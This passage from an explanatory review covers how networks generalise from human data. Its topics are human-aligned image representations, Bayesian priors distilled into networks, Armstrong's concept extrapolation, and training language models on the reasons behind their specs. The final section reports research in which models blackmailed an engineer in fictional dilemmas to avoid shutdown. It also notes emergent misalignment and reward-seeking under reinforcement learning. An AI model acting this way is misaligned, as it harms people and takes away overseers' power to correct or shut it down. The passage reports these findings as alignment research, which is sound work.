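A network trained to extend data as people would may also fail. Suppose people label N cases for training and the network then labels 10N more. If each answer had a 1/(10N) chance of being disastrous, the network would have about a 90% chance of giving no disastrous answers in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted that the scheme guarantees only good average performance and needs a separate defence against rare failures. He still thought it was an improvement,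 because without it nobody would know which answers were bad. He also expected an image classifier trained this way to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### Retraining image networks on human judgments

Image networks allow a more direct approach, because people can show which objects they find similar without explaining why. *Human alignment of neural network representations* found that a linear transformation of a network's representations could bring them much closer to people's judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) retrained the networks themselves in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*.

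The researchers started with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people had made about pictures of 1,854 objects. They transformed the representations of one network, the teacher, to match these choices and how uncertain people were about them. The teacher's choices then matched people's 61.7% of the time. The best possible score was about 66.7%, because people often disagree. The researchers then used the teacher to label ten million sets of three ImageNet photographs, and trained other networks to reproduce those labels, with a penalty for moving too far from their original parameters.

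To test the result, they collected new choices from 473 people. Some sets contained objects from very different categories, some contained objects from a single category, and others tested the boundaries between categories. The table shows how often networks picked the same odd one out as most people.

| Objects compared | Before retraining | After retraining | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|
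| Very different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

A network can score higher than the people because the majority's answer is more predictable than an individual's. Retraining changed comparisons between very different things the most. Before retraining, a standard classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits that shared their colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards as similar to other animals.

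The retrained networks also did better in unfamiliar conditions. When they learned new categories from one labelled picture each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons, in one case to 2.7 times its original level. All the networks improved on tests where the training and test pictures showed different subgroups of the same categories. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on unaltered photographs that fool most networks. One classifier even improved on aerial photographs of land use, where seeing more like a human might have hurt accuracy.

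This is good evidence that a more human prior can help a network outside its training data. But people chose the categories in these tests, so networks that group objects as people do had an advantage they might not have with, for example, protein structures. The method also needs millions of human choices, and it did not help in 8 of the 40 comparisons. In earlier work, a transformation that matched people slightly more closely did worse on other tasks, though Muttenthaler and colleagues found hardly any trade-off with their version. They warn that human judgment has flaws and contradictions, so a perfect match may not be desirable.

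### Distilling a Bayesian model into a network

Psychologists sometimes specify a human-like prior exactly in a Bayesian model of learning. Such models learn from very few examples but are too slow for large amounts of realistic data. McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to transfer the prior of one of these models to a neural network in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*.

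The model concerns formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule. The strings AB, ABAB and ABABAB, for example, belong to a language whose rule is "one or more copies of AB". Languages with short definitions are more probable under the model. The transfer works as follows:

1. Draw a language at random from the Bayesian model.
2. Train a copy of the network on some strings from that language.
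3. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
4. Adjust the original network's starting parameters so that the next copy would learn that language better.

After 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages. It needed about as few examples as a Bayesian learner from earlier work, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. It also took at most five minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian learner. When the researchers left repetition out of the Bayesian model, the network did worse on languages with repetition, which suggests it had learned the preferences they intended. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) used the same kind of method to help networks learn concepts quickly.

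The benefits were much smaller in English. McCoy and Griffiths trained networks on 8.6 million words that parents spoke to their children and measured perplexity, which is lower when a network predicts the next word better. The distilled network scored 19.66 and the ordinary one 19.75. The distilled network was usually better at long chains of phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen". It also responded more strongly to repeated sentences, but this effect remained when the researchers removed the part of the Bayesian model they thought had caused it. They concluded that the method reliably transfers a bias within the range of the training languages but has less predictable effects outside it.

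Well et al. (2026) doubt that the network acquired a Bayesian prior. They think it only got a good starting point, which further training can undo. McCoy and Griffiths had trained their networks very briefly on each new language. When Well et al. trained one of these networks for longer, it fitted the training strings increasingly well but got worse at predicting new ones. A Bayesian learner would not normally overfit like this, because its prior keeps counting against needlessly complicated rules.

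They also tested a language whose strings are some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 As, the network got a perfect score on the original test, which considered only the 25 most common strings. The true rule has no limit, but the network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 As, or 45 after training on 100,000 strings. Only about one string in five million has more than 38 As, so a test on typical strings would almost never reveal the failure.

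Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, give a possible explanation. They found that this kind of training builds useful mechanisms, such as counters, into a network instead of a general preference for simple languages. Training on one well-chosen language could help as much as training on 5,000 languages.

Both sides can agree that the network's inductive bias changed. The failure on long strings favours the critics' account of what changed, since a network biased toward the short rule would have kept counting. To apply this method to values, someone would first have to write down the human prior as a Bayesian model, and nobody has a model of moral judgment as precise as the ones for formal languages.

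Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) transferred a way of reasoning instead, by training large language models to imitate a Bayesian learner as it updated its beliefs. The models became better at probabilistic reasoning in general. This training could help a model use evidence about what people want better, but it would not supply the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed are necessary to interpret that evidence.

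### Keeping several readings of a goal

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove that theorem, has also proposed a way to postpone the choice between rules. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI that is rewarded for pictures of smiling people. Every smiling picture has the word "happy" written on it, and every other picture has "sad". The AI then learns to change the text, so it can produce a picture of a miserable person labelled "happy". Armstrong wants the AI to notice when two features that always occurred together no longer do, and to list the goals that fit its past rewards. People could then say which one they intended.

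This would have helped in CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of the level throughout training and was moved elsewhere only afterward. A person could have told the agent which of the two to pursue by answering a single question. The network doesn't need to share people's prior, because the method gets new evidence in cases where the prior would otherwise determine how the network generalizes.

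The approach needs some way to limit the number of candidate features. Armstrong describes pictures with one handwritten digit above another, where both digits are 0 or both are 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A network could equally well use the upper left curve of one zero, or any of hundreds of other details. Armstrong proposes looking at new, unlabelled pictures. If many of them show a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if the left and right halves of digits vary separately, it is between left and right.

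He and his colleagues had tested the idea mainly on image classification and were only beginning to extend it to agents. He knew of no theory showing that it must work or must fail for human values. His hopeful example was the statement that "all men are created equal", which people gradually extended until it supported votes for women. But he also described cases with too many possible readings, where choosing the wrong one would do too much harm. An AI would also have to notice that its goal had become ambiguous before it acted on the wrong reading, and people would have to understand the situation well enough to answer its questions.

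### Teaching language models the reasons

Developers can explain to a language model what they mean by their examples, and a difference in framing alone can change what the model learns. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code did not become hostile when the conversations presented the code as educational.

Anthropic has proposed model spec midtraining, which changes a model's learned prior by adding a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied artificial documents about its spec, the description of how its developers want it to behave. The documents explain the principles in the spec and why the developers chose them. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour follows. The researchers reason that examples alone often fit several principles, so the documents should make the model more likely to learn the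 intended one.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of related methods. Earlier work at Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on scenarios very similar to the test made blackmail much rarer but did not improve the model's behaviour on a separate automated assessment. The model had apparently learned how to behave in that kind of scene without learning a broader principle.

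A different dataset worked better. In its conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice, so the AI is never in the position it faces in the test. Three million tokens of this data improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and improved results on the separate assessment more. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character and values it wants the model to have) and stories about AIs that behave admirably also helped. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that the constitutional documents alone cut misalignment to less than a third of its previous level, and that training on reasons was about four times as effective as training on demonstrations from the same data.

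These results fit the idea that a stated reason excludes some of the rules a model could infer from a demonstration alone. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer may have learned to respect people, or only to be careful in stories about shutdown. A model that also learns why blackmail is wrong has more evidence for the first rule. The method also needed little data.

It is harder to tell whether the models adopted the reasons or just learned to produce text that fits them. A model can understand a principle without acting on it, and the tests used artificial situations that a model might recognise. The documents also express values one company chose. A model that generalizes as its constitution suggests agrees with the people who wrote it, but other people might extend the same examples differently.

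In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI says it is exploring a similar approach, using training methods meant to teach models why the spec's principles matter. OpenAI wrote earlier that the spec's preamble should help settle ambiguous cases.

Later training may weaken any of these effects. In one study, Anthropic used AI systems to find ways of correcting misbehaviour, but it had not checked whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Such training rewards whatever scores well, including conduct that the stated reasons were meant to prevent. Anthropic also cautioned that its automated tests only approximate real misalignment.
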